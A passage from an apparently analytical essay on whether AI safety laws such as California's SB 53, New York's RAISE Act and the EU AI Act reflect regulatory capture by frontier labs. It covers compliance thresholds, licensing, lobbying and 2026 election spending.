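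The statement is good evidence that Anthropic does not control the best-known safety groups, but it is poor evidence that the company's lobbying was self-serving, because it mentions no specific law or provision. Other critics on the safety side make nearly the opposite complaint. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of one author's claim that Anthropic had "lobbied against strong regulation". That claim fits the record of SB 1047 better.

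Yandle's theory could apply to the statement itself. Some signers run AI companies or promote open models and might gain if Anthropic lost customers or political influence. The safety advocates who also signed gave the attack moral authority. Nothing suggests that either group was insincere or paid the other, so the example mainly shows how easily one can find bootleggers and Baptists on any side of this dispute.

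### Which theory the record fits

The idea of a single industry cartel fits the evidence poorly, since it would have predicted that OpenAI, Google and Meta would support SB 1047 in 2024, and all three objected. Peltzman's view that industries often resist new regulation and then help to shape it fits much better. His model of compromise also fits the change from SB 1047 to SB 53, which gave safety advocates a law without the liability and audits that the labs had disliked.

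Yandle's claim that lasting regulation needs both bootleggers and Baptists also has some support. SB 1047 had committed moral campaigners but only lukewarm help from one lab, and it failed. SB 53 had the campaigners and Anthropic's full endorsement, and it became law. However, SB 53 was also much less demanding, so it might have passed without Anthropic.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good was already writing about controlling machines cleverer than people, so the moral campaigners did not need to get the idea from the labs.

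Sacks makes a narrower accusation, that one lab is seeking an advantage over the others, which could be true even if the industry is divided. Anthropic's opponents can point out that it already had a safety plan when it asked California to require one. But a lab that sincerely feared AI would often behave the same way.

A lab can choose to race and still support a law that would slow it down along with its rival. Suppose that two labs each earn 10 if both race and 9 if both slow down. If only one slows down, it earns 4 and the other earns 13. A lab that cares only about profit will race, and it will oppose a law that slows both, because 9 is less than 10. Now suppose that a lab also values the reduction in danger at 3 when both slow down and at 1 when only one does. It still does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but it prefers the law because both labs slowing down is worth 12 to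 it, while both racing is worth 10.

| | Profit only | Profit and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 10 | 10 |
| This lab slows down alone | 4 | 5 |
| This lab races alone | 13 | 14 |
| Both slow down | 9 | 12 |

A sincere lab could therefore weaken its own safety pledges while asking the government to restrain everyone, as the November signers accused Anthropic of doing. A weakened pledge does not show that the company's support for regulation is insincere. The signers may still be right to object, because a company that believes it is endangering people has choices other than racing.

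A third kind of lab cares only about profit but expects a detail of the law to hurt its rival, which makes the law worth 11 to it. This lab supports the law as long as the detail remains. If legislators remove the detail, the law is worth 9 to this lab and it should drop its support, whereas the sincere lab still values the law at 12. The most useful test therefore comes from Yandle's point about details, and it is whether a lab still supports the law after losing its advantage.

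Anthropic's position on SB 1047 could have come from principle or commercial interest, because the amendments mostly reduced the bill's costs to the company, which any company might want. Its later behavior is slightly more informative. In August 2024 it wrote that stricter, more prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years, and in 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases. This consistency suggests sincerity, because Anthropic made the forecast when it was smaller and had less to gain from a barrier to entry. But by 2026 it was a market leader, so a skeptic can say that its commercial interest had simply come to match its stated principles.

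Anthropic's private lobbying would be better evidence. The accusation would be much stronger if its staff pushed legislators harder for provisions against distillation or open-weight models than for audits of Anthropic's own work, and hard to sustain if they defended requirements that cost Anthropic more than its rivals.

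## Whether AI safety rules shut out smaller rivals

The prediction that AI safety rules will entrench the frontier labs is mostly about costs, so anyone can check it against the laws, whatever the labs' motives were. Economists call the underlying strategy "raising rivals' costs," in which a company gains an advantage through a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the standard account of raising rivals' costs in a 1983 article. A company that tries to ruin a competitor by cutting prices loses money first and may never recover it. Raising the competitor's costs doesn't require that loss, and it can be profitable even if the competitor survives. A rival with higher costs sells less and charges more, which lets the first company charge more too. That company can profit even if its own costs go up, as long as its price rises by more than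 its cost per unit.

If a rule adds $1 to small firms' cost per unit and 20 cents to the market leader's, and the market price rises by 60 cents, the leader earns 40 cents more per unit. But if the rule exempts small firms, their costs don't change, the price hardly moves, and the leader earns about 20 cents less per unit. So a lab that wanted to raise small rivals' costs would have little reason to support a law that exempts them.

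A small American coal company made a similar accusation in a lawsuit that reached the Supreme Court in 1965. It alleged that the miners' union and the large mines had agreed to impose high wages on the whole industry. The large mines used more machinery and fewer workers, so the same wage added less to their cost per ton.

### Fixed costs and the size of a company

Compliance can work like the coal wage because much of its cost is fixed. A safety plan takes about as long to write for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. The table shows a hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year as a share of revenue, with and without an exemption for companies with revenue of $500 million or less.

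| Annual revenue | Share of revenue, no threshold | Share of revenue, $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0 |
| Just under $500 million | 1% | 0 |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The threshold spares companies below it a burden that would have been ruinous, but a company just above it still pays a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does. If a safety law entrenches the largest companies, the rivals it harms are more likely to be medium-sized companies than startups.

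For a company that wants to train frontier models, it may also be better to compare compliance costs with training costs than with revenue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the number of American firms that do it at five to ten. If a newcomer plans to spend $500 million on a model, $5 million of compliance adds 1 percent to the cost. That could deter some entrants, but the cost of the model itself is a much better explanation of why there are so few frontier labs.

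### What happened to small banks, websites and factories

Andreessen and McCune both cite the Dodd-Frank Act as a warning. Fixed costs do burden small banks. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported in 2016 that compliance accounted for 8.7 percent of non-interest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets, compared with 2.9 percent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. These figures cover all banking regulation, not only Dodd-Frank.

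The Dodd-Frank Act is harder to blame for the disappearance of small banks. The United States had about 14,500 commercial banks in 1984 and about 6,500 in 2010, the year the act passed, a decline of about 3 percent a year. By 2020 it had about 4,400, a decline of about 4 percent a year. At the earlier rate, about 4,800 would have remained, so the old trend accounts for all but roughly 400 of the 2,100 banks lost in that decade. The financial crisis presumably caused some of those 400 losses.

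Almost no new banks opened after the crisis, which looks more like the effect of an entry barrier. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, modeled decisions to open banks between 1976 and 2013. They estimated that at least 75 percent of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable. Regulation could explain up to a quarter of the fall, which is not trivial but is far from what McCune describes.

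The European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, offers stronger evidence for the accelerationists. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked how more than 27,000 popular websites used outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms. Within a week of the law taking effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, including those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 percent. Most of these changes faded by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted among advertising suppliers.

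The economist Rebecca Janssen and her colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They found that the same law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that launches of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the apps' value in the long run, not counting any gains in privacy.

The data protection law applies to companies of nearly every size, so this evidence is more relevant to AI rules without a threshold than to those with one. But websites seem to have dropped small suppliers partly because a large one looked like a safer partner, and a threshold would not solve that problem. Similarly, a hospital or bank might refuse to buy AI from a company without an independent audit, even if the law did not require that company to have one.

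In a 1987 study, Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that workplace safety and pollution rules fell hardest on small firms. They distinguished two reasons a rule can hurt some firms more than others. Compliance may cost those firms more, or inspectors may enforce the rule more strictly against them. A threshold addresses the first reason but not the second. Carpenter and Moss's objection to the study concerns intent and does not undermine the finding about burdens.

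Regulation can sometimes burden larger producers more, however. A 2013 study by Randy Becker, Carl Pasurka and Ronald Shadbegian found that larger American manufacturing plants spent more on pollution control per dollar of output than smaller ones. Exemptions and gentler enforcement for small plants may have outweighed the advantages of size.

### Who the AI laws cover

The main American AI safety laws are aimed at the largest developers, though the laws identify those developers in different ways. The table lists the thresholds in four laws and bills. The 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> figures are the numbers of computing operations used to train a model.

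| | Models covered | Who has the heaviest duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million in computing costs | Any developer of a covered model | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
| RAISE Act, final version | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
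| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Developers of models with "systemic risk", whatever their revenue | In force for these models |

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" among its aims. A company that trains a model above the computing threshold but has less than $500 million in revenue must still report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses. It does not have to write a safety plan or publish risk assessments. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the $500 million, so a large company cannot escape the full duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

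New York's RAISE Act first covered models that had cost more than $100 million in computing power, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended law uses California's revenue threshold instead. Governor Hochul signed that version on March 27, 2026.

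This change helps well-funded newcomers. A startup that has raised $1 billion, spends $150 million to train one model and sells almost nothing would have faced the full duties under the original RAISE Act or SB 1047. Under the final version, it faces only the lighter ones. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The change is good for competition, but it is an odd way to measure danger, because low sales don't make a developer's model safer.

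The EU's rules are harder on small developers than the American ones. Extra duties begin at a tenth of the computing power set in the American rules, and a company above that threshold must test its model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents even if it has hardly any revenue. The law lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used, but making that argument also costs money. Europe is therefore the best place to start testing the accelerationists' prediction.

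### Amodei's claim about small competitors

The texts of the laws mostly support Amodei's claim, which Kahn reported in August 2026, that Anthropic's proposals burden the leading companies more than smaller ones. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, imposes its heaviest duties only on large developers. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's federal proposal of June 2026 includes civil penalties tied to a company's global annual revenue, so the same violation would cost a large company more.

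Penalties in the existing laws are much smaller. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's amendment cut the state's maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. A penalty tied to revenue would therefore be a real change, and an established lab would not obviously want it.

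Amodei's claim is weaker for distillation. Anthropic's June framework asks frontier developers to have ways to report distillation attacks to a government agency. A crackdown on these attacks would protect leading developers from imitators, even if there are other reasons for it.

His argument about duties is also stronger than his argument about market position. A law can impose more duties on the labs and still strengthen their market position if, for instance, large customers treat compliance as a mark of quality.

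### Whether SB 1047 would have banned open source

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed, did not ban open source, though McCune wrote that it proposed "banning open source". The bill required developers to be able to shut down a covered model. They could not do this for copies on other people's computers, but the final text limited the duty to copies they controlled.

The bill also probably would not have covered any open-weight model available at the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest well-known one, took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, well under half the bill's threshold. Hobbyists and university laboratories were even further below it.

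Meta warned that SB 1047 would lead developers to stop releasing open-weight models, and the bill's text gives that warning some support. The bill required a developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor modified versions of it would enable a catastrophe. If someone spent less than $10 million modifying a covered model, the original developer remained responsible for the result.

McCune's complaint that some versions of the bill would have reached individual programmers also has some basis. Early drafts lacked the later cost test and covered models expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. As training methods improved, a cheap model could eventually have been covered. Legislators fixed this before passing the bill. McCune's argument therefore applies to a draft and to a possible side effect of the final bill, but not to the bill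 as he described it.

### How a threshold could fail

Andreessen Horowitz and other opponents of these laws have replied that a threshold protects startups less than it appears to. Lawmakers can lower it later, people who modify open-weight models can be held liable, and a company may limit its growth to stay below it.

The worry that thresholds could be lowered is reasonable. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, and its findings mention that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation. But the department must aim for definitions that cover "well-resourced" developers, and changing them would take another vote, before which startups and their investors could lobby again. They have done this fairly well so far, since both California and New York ended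 up with lighter rules for small developers than those in the original bills.

A computing threshold can also come to cover more companies without a new vote. If the price of computing power fell by 30 percent a year, a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $17 million five years later, and more companies could afford to cross the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. The revenue test would still exempt them from the heaviest duties in California and New York, but the EU has no such test.

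In other cases a computing threshold may cover too little. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that developers are turning from larger initial training runs to methods such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in later training, but not the computing power a model uses while answering. A company could therefore build a very capable model and stay below the threshold, which would help small rivals but create a safety problem.

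SB 53 protects startups that build on existing models more than its opponents might expect. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, the required amount of computing power, so a startup that downloads a frontier model and adjusts it cheaply does not inherit the original developer's duties. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power. However, a person harmed by a modified model can still bring an ordinary lawsuit against whoever modified it.

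The best evidence that thresholds deter growth comes from banking. Dodd-Frank imposes extra requirements on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and originally imposed further ones at $50 billion. Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson found that, after the act passed, banks just below these thresholds grew more slowly and charged more for loans, as one would expect if they were trying to stay below them.

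The table of compliance costs shows how the same thing could happen in AI. Suppose a company keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit. At $500 million in revenue, it earns $100 million and owes nothing for compliance. Above $500 million, it has to pay $5 million, which takes another $25 million in revenue to earn back. The company is therefore better off with revenue of $500 million than with any amount between $500 million and $525 million.

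A bank that grows by 5 percent a year would spend a year in that range and might well decide to stay out of it. A successful AI company would grow through the range so quickly that it would hardly notice. Kahn reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $65 billion in August 2026, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. At that rate, revenue rises by 5 percent in about a week. The deterrent would be much stronger if companies above the line needed permission to release a product, because the cost would then be far more than $5 million.

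### Disclosure and licensing

Complying with a disclosure law mainly takes staff time. SB 53 lets a developer publish its report when it releases the model, and a developer that already publishes a technical description of each model can put the required information there. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, California chose to start with transparency and build the evidence for any later regulation. A disclosure law can still favor the labs a little, because they were already doing most of what it requires.

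Licensing adds delay, which is especially hard on a company with one product. Suppose a startup spends $10 million a month and has nothing to sell until its model is licensed. A three-month review costs it $30 million, six times the compliance cost in the earlier example, and it may run out of money before the review ends. A lab with $50 billion in annual revenue can keep selling its older models. If the new model would have increased revenue by 10 percent, the lab loses $1.25 billion over the three months, which is about forty times the startup's loss, but it will survive.

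A licensing law could exempt small companies, as disclosure laws do. But an exemption is harder to justify when the law is meant to stop dangerous models before release, because the danger depends on the model, not the size of the company. Legislators who want strong protection against catastrophe therefore have a reason to set the threshold by capability, which would cover a small company that makes a breakthrough.

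Good measurements of what AI safety laws cost companies do not seem to exist yet. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. In 2021, before the EU's AI Act passed, the European Commission forecast that its requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, and another €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had to set up a quality management system from scratch. The second figure is a fixed cost of the kind accelerationists worry about. At the high estimate, it would be 3.3 percent of revenue for a company with €10 million in sales. But these forecasts concern ordinary business software and are of little use for estimating the cost of testing a frontier model for biological or cyber risks.

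### Whom Amodei's November plan would hold back

Amodei's plan of November 2026 goes well beyond disclosure. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would have to assess a frontier model's risks every time they began training it or using it internally. A government agency, or government-licensed outside testers, could block a model's training as well as its release. Parekh calls this "something close to a license to train" and considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

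The plan's speed limit would mainly hold back the leading lab. A lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it used a significantly more capable model to help develop the next one. Suppose two labs each take six months to produce a new generation of models, and one is six months ahead. If a 90-day wait lengthens only the leader's cycle, to nine months, its lead shrinks to three months after one generation and disappears after two. In practice the leader would lose less ground, because its researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Once the follower caught up, its new models would also advance the frontier, so it would have to wait too.

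A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose this speed limit. Anthropic has also adopted a voluntary 14-day version. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's remark that the company's six-week training delay is "very substantial" when American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". The 14 days are much less than he wants the law to require, as one would expect of a lab that is willing to slow down but reluctant to do so alone. A lab behind its rivals might also like the speed limit, so how the limit affects Anthropic depends on who is ahead when the law comes into force.

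The power to block training is more worrying for competition. It would not affect small companies that stay behind the frontier, but a challenger that hoped to overtake the leaders would first have to show the agency that its safety and security had kept pace with its model's abilities. The established labs are well ahead in this work. Parekh reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and is moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work, while a new lab might have fewer than 100 employees in total.

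Amodei's choice of method matters because, in Yandle's view, bootleggers care most about the details. In September he had suggested either limiting the computing power that labs use for capabilities research or blocking models that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers the threshold. A limit on computing power would hurt the companies with the most chips, however good their safety work. A capability threshold would favor a lab that is good at safety, which Anthropic considers itself to be. Amodei's public reason, that labs should have an incentive to make models safer and not just to build them more slowly, is also sensible. The choice alone doesn't show whether that reason or the advantage to Anthropic mattered more to him.

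He also wants any federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed. Following several sets of state rules would cost more than following one, and a large company could afford the extra cost more easily than a medium-sized company. But as long as states kept a high revenue threshold, the labs would pay almost all of it.

The plan's effect would depend largely on the agency. If it treated applications alike and decided quickly, the plan could slow the leading labs without benefiting them much. If it was slow, understaffed or friendly to the companies it knew best, it could keep a new lab from reaching the frontier. Amodei, who had recently experienced arbitrary and secretive decisions, has asked for a defined administrative process to prevent them.

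### The release controls of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI models. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), the order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary system for developers to ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to be covered.

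Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the company had to withdraw them. The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5, the version that had been open to the public. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed in late June that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations.

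The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing" system. Officials in the administration that created it had warned that licensing would let the leading labs shut out everyone else, but the system held back two of those labs. For 19 days, anyone who wanted Anthropic's best models had to use something else, and Stratfor warned that the controls could help Chinese competitors. At least in the short run, this is close to the opposite of what accelerationists argue government control over releases would do.

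The controls did harm some smaller companies that buy access to AI models. A startup that builds products on other companies' models is at a disadvantage if a few vetted firms can use GPT-5.6 and it can't. Those firms are likely to be large, or at least well known to the government. The accelerationist argument focuses on the handful of companies that might train rival models, but far more companies depend on getting the best models at the same time as their competitors.

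In the longer term, secrecy could turn the controls into an entry barrier. The government finalized its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. OpenAI and Anthropic can call the officials involved, but a new developer has to guess whether the government will let it sell what it makes, as does an investor deciding whether to fund it.

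Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system arbitrary and voiced a suspicion that the administration was using it against a company it disliked. If so, the danger for competition is favoritism, which could hurt a large company one month and a small one the next. By contrast, SB 53 addresses this uncertainty by requiring California officials, when they recommend changes to its thresholds, to consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law will apply to it and whether outsiders could verify the answer.

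## Industry influence that weakens or blocks AI rules

A company can also profit by keeping a safety rule weak or preventing it. This is corrosive capture if the rule would have served the public. But stopping a rule that would have done more harm than good benefits the public, whatever the company's motives.

### What policy experts have seen

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024 about how companies were influencing American AI policy. The experts were congressional staffers, academics, a foundation's grantmakers, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, including a few in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI (models such as GPT-4 that can do many tasks). The table shows the channels of influence the experts named most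 often.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or equipping researchers in ways that favor industry's views | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about AI systems, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
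| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored articles, joint events, ties with journalists | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them said that entry barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars. These views are nearly the reverse of Andreessen's account. One former congressional staffer came closer to his account, suggesting that large companies may want the law to require what they already do so that competitors have to match them.

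The counts show which channels these experts considered important, but not how often companies used them or whether they worked. The interviewer showed each expert a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, and the list may have prompted some answers. The sample was not random and included nobody from the labs. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might well have disagreed about whether a particular law served the public.

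Companies might influence AI rules by overwhelming regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This is decent evidence against this form of influence. But officials may give more weight to a lab's unsupported statement about its own model than to academic research, and companies that make their case in private meetings may not need to comment at all.

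Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, were much more alarmed. They marked 249 instances of "capture mechanisms" in 100 news articles and urged the public to treat the problem as an emergency. Their 27 mechanisms include exaggerating what AI can do, complaining of unfair treatment and breaking existing laws. Some of this is bad behavior, but none of it changes a rule by itself. The method also relied heavily on judgment. The two people who read each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35, though they later resolved their differences through discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but in 3 percent of the 75 from Reuters, so the total depends heavily on which articles they read. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure the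 extent of capture.

Three recent campaigns are documented well enough to compare with Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture, which requires an account of the public interest that is open to challenge, a policy shift away from that interest, and deliberate industry action that caused the shift.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated AI mainly by its use and had no duties for general-purpose models. Legislators later began adding such duties, and companies tried to limit them. In a 2022 paper that Time later published, OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. Two experts in Wei and colleagues' study mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined the AI startup Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Another described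 industry attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold for the strictest duties. In November 2023, the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

The companies did not get most of this. The 2024 Act has binding duties for general-purpose models, and its partial exemption for open-source developers does not cover models with systemic risk. The law is further from what the companies wanted than the 2021 draft was, so the second part of the standard is not met. A critic could instead compare the law with stricter versions that legislators considered, but would have to show that those versions were better for the public.

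Industry could also influence the rules while officials worked out the details. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), legislators left the late provisions rather vague and relied on a code of practice to fill them in, which companies then influenced considerably. Birhane and colleagues write that successive drafts weakened the code until its human rights protections were optional. *MÖVE* (2026), an evaluation of language models for German public bodies, notes that Meta still refused to sign the code and xAI accepted only the security chapter. It also found that companies that signed were barely more open about their models than companies that didn't, with average scores of 27.6 and 26.3. This may mean that the code demanded little, but much of the information it requires goes to regulators and business customers rather than the public.

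The later delay is a better candidate for capture. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. That November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applications or assesses loans, as Euronews (2025) reported. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect in July 2026 and moved the start date for most of these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into other products to August 2028.

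Companies again did not get everything they asked for. The 2025 letter also sought a pause in the duties for general-purpose models, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the new law leaves those duties in place. The law also bans more uses of AI and gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The frontier labs therefore gained less from the delay than companies that sell or use hiring and lending software.

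Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, have tried to trace industry's influence on the Commission's wider package of proposals, which also covered data protection. Their *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the proposals with companies' lobbying papers. For example, the trade association CCIA had asked the EU to confirm that companies have a "legitimate interest" in using personal data to train AI, and the Commission proposed a new article to much the same effect. The groups also report that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) counts seven close matches among the eight changes that the two groups traced.

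These documents show that companies asked for the changes before the Commission proposed them, but not that the requests affected what the Commission did. The two groups themselves say that insurers, rather than technology companies, seem to have been decisive in the change on automated decisions. Several of the closest matches concern data protection law, which the July 2026 regulation does not rewrite.

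The delay fairly easily meets two parts of the standard. People who apply for jobs or loans will arguably have less protection for 16 months, and companies openly campaigned for a postponement. It is harder to show that the delay went against the public interest. The official reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, and those standards were late. Enforcing a rule that nobody knows how to follow could cost a lot and protect few people. This defense would be much weaker if companies had caused the lateness themselves. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that some companies might be deliberately slowing the standards bodies down. One person's suspicion does not establish this, but minutes and drafts from those bodies could help confirm or refute it.

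### The campaign to override state laws

The American campaign began in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws specifically about AI. Amodei publicly opposed the ban as too blunt. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters tried again that autumn with a defense bill and failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. A president cannot repeal a state's law by order, although Birhane and colleagues describe this one as banning state-level AI regulation.

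Some companies stated their aims openly. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, says in the firm's *Who Regulates AI?* that it supported the ten-year ban. The firm argues that states should police harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, while Congress decides how companies may build it. Otherwise, it says, one large state could set the rules for the whole country, and startups would struggle with paperwork from fifty states.

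This is a reasonable way to divide responsibilities, but the 2025 ban did not follow it. The ban would also have blocked state laws on particular uses, such as how doctors may use AI. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who shares the firm's concerns and appears in the same discussion, said states could properly pass that kind of law. The firm's warning about more than 1,000 state bills should also be discounted somewhat, because Frazier said the vast majority were narrow and dealt with local matters.

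Preemption could leave the public just as safe at less cost if a federal law as strict as California's replaced fifty sets of rules. The ten-year ban included no such law, so its critics can satisfy the first part of the standard by arguing that people would have lost useful protections and gained nothing comparable. For the third part, the companies' statements and lobbying are good evidence of effort. But the second part fails because the policy did not change, so this was at most attempted capture. California's SB 53 stayed in force, and New York and Illinois passed laws of their own.

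The campaign could still have had an effect without winning a vote. Governor Hochul obtained amendments that loosened New York's RAISE Act in the same month that Trump signed his order, and a state that expects a federal lawsuit may write a more cautious law. But she also wanted to match California's law, and companies had objected to the bill long before the order. Her office's correspondence from those weeks would be better evidence than the timing.

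### The money in the 2026 elections

Both sides of the AI industry spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Two super PAC networks received nearly all the attention.

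| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic gave at least $20 million to a linked nonprofit |
| New York's 12th District primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

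Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten its target, but Lasher held similar views on the issue. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and still lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total for the two networks in this race, $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

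Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) likewise concludes that groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn money into victories.

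A super PAC can make its record look better by backing candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that served as a model for Leading the Future, won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of 18 competitive races. Any wins that the AI networks claim in safe seats are weak evidence of influence for the same reason.

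Leading the Future's donors clearly meant to influence policy, so intent is easier to establish here than in most alleged cases of capture. But no rule has changed as a result of the spending, so the case again fails the second part of the standard. The spending might still work by frightening legislators. A legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and nobody would know. Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether legislators in competitive districts sponsored fewer AI bills after the June primary than colleagues in safe ones. The threat may also have weakened, since both networks did badly in November.

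The same test applies to Public First. If its candidates had won and passed a law that protected Anthropic from competitors, critics could reasonably have investigated it as entry-barrier capture, but so far there is no such law. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's gift on elections. But money for the nonprofit's other work can free up its remaining funds for campaigns, which makes the restriction less effective.

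### Bootleggers and Baptists against regulation

Yandle's theory also applies to campaigns for weaker rules, as when a civil rights group repeated the Florida utility's case for them. In AI, the possible bootleggers are the investors and labs that want fewer state laws. The moral case comes from people who care about free enterprise, cheaper goods and services, or competition with China.

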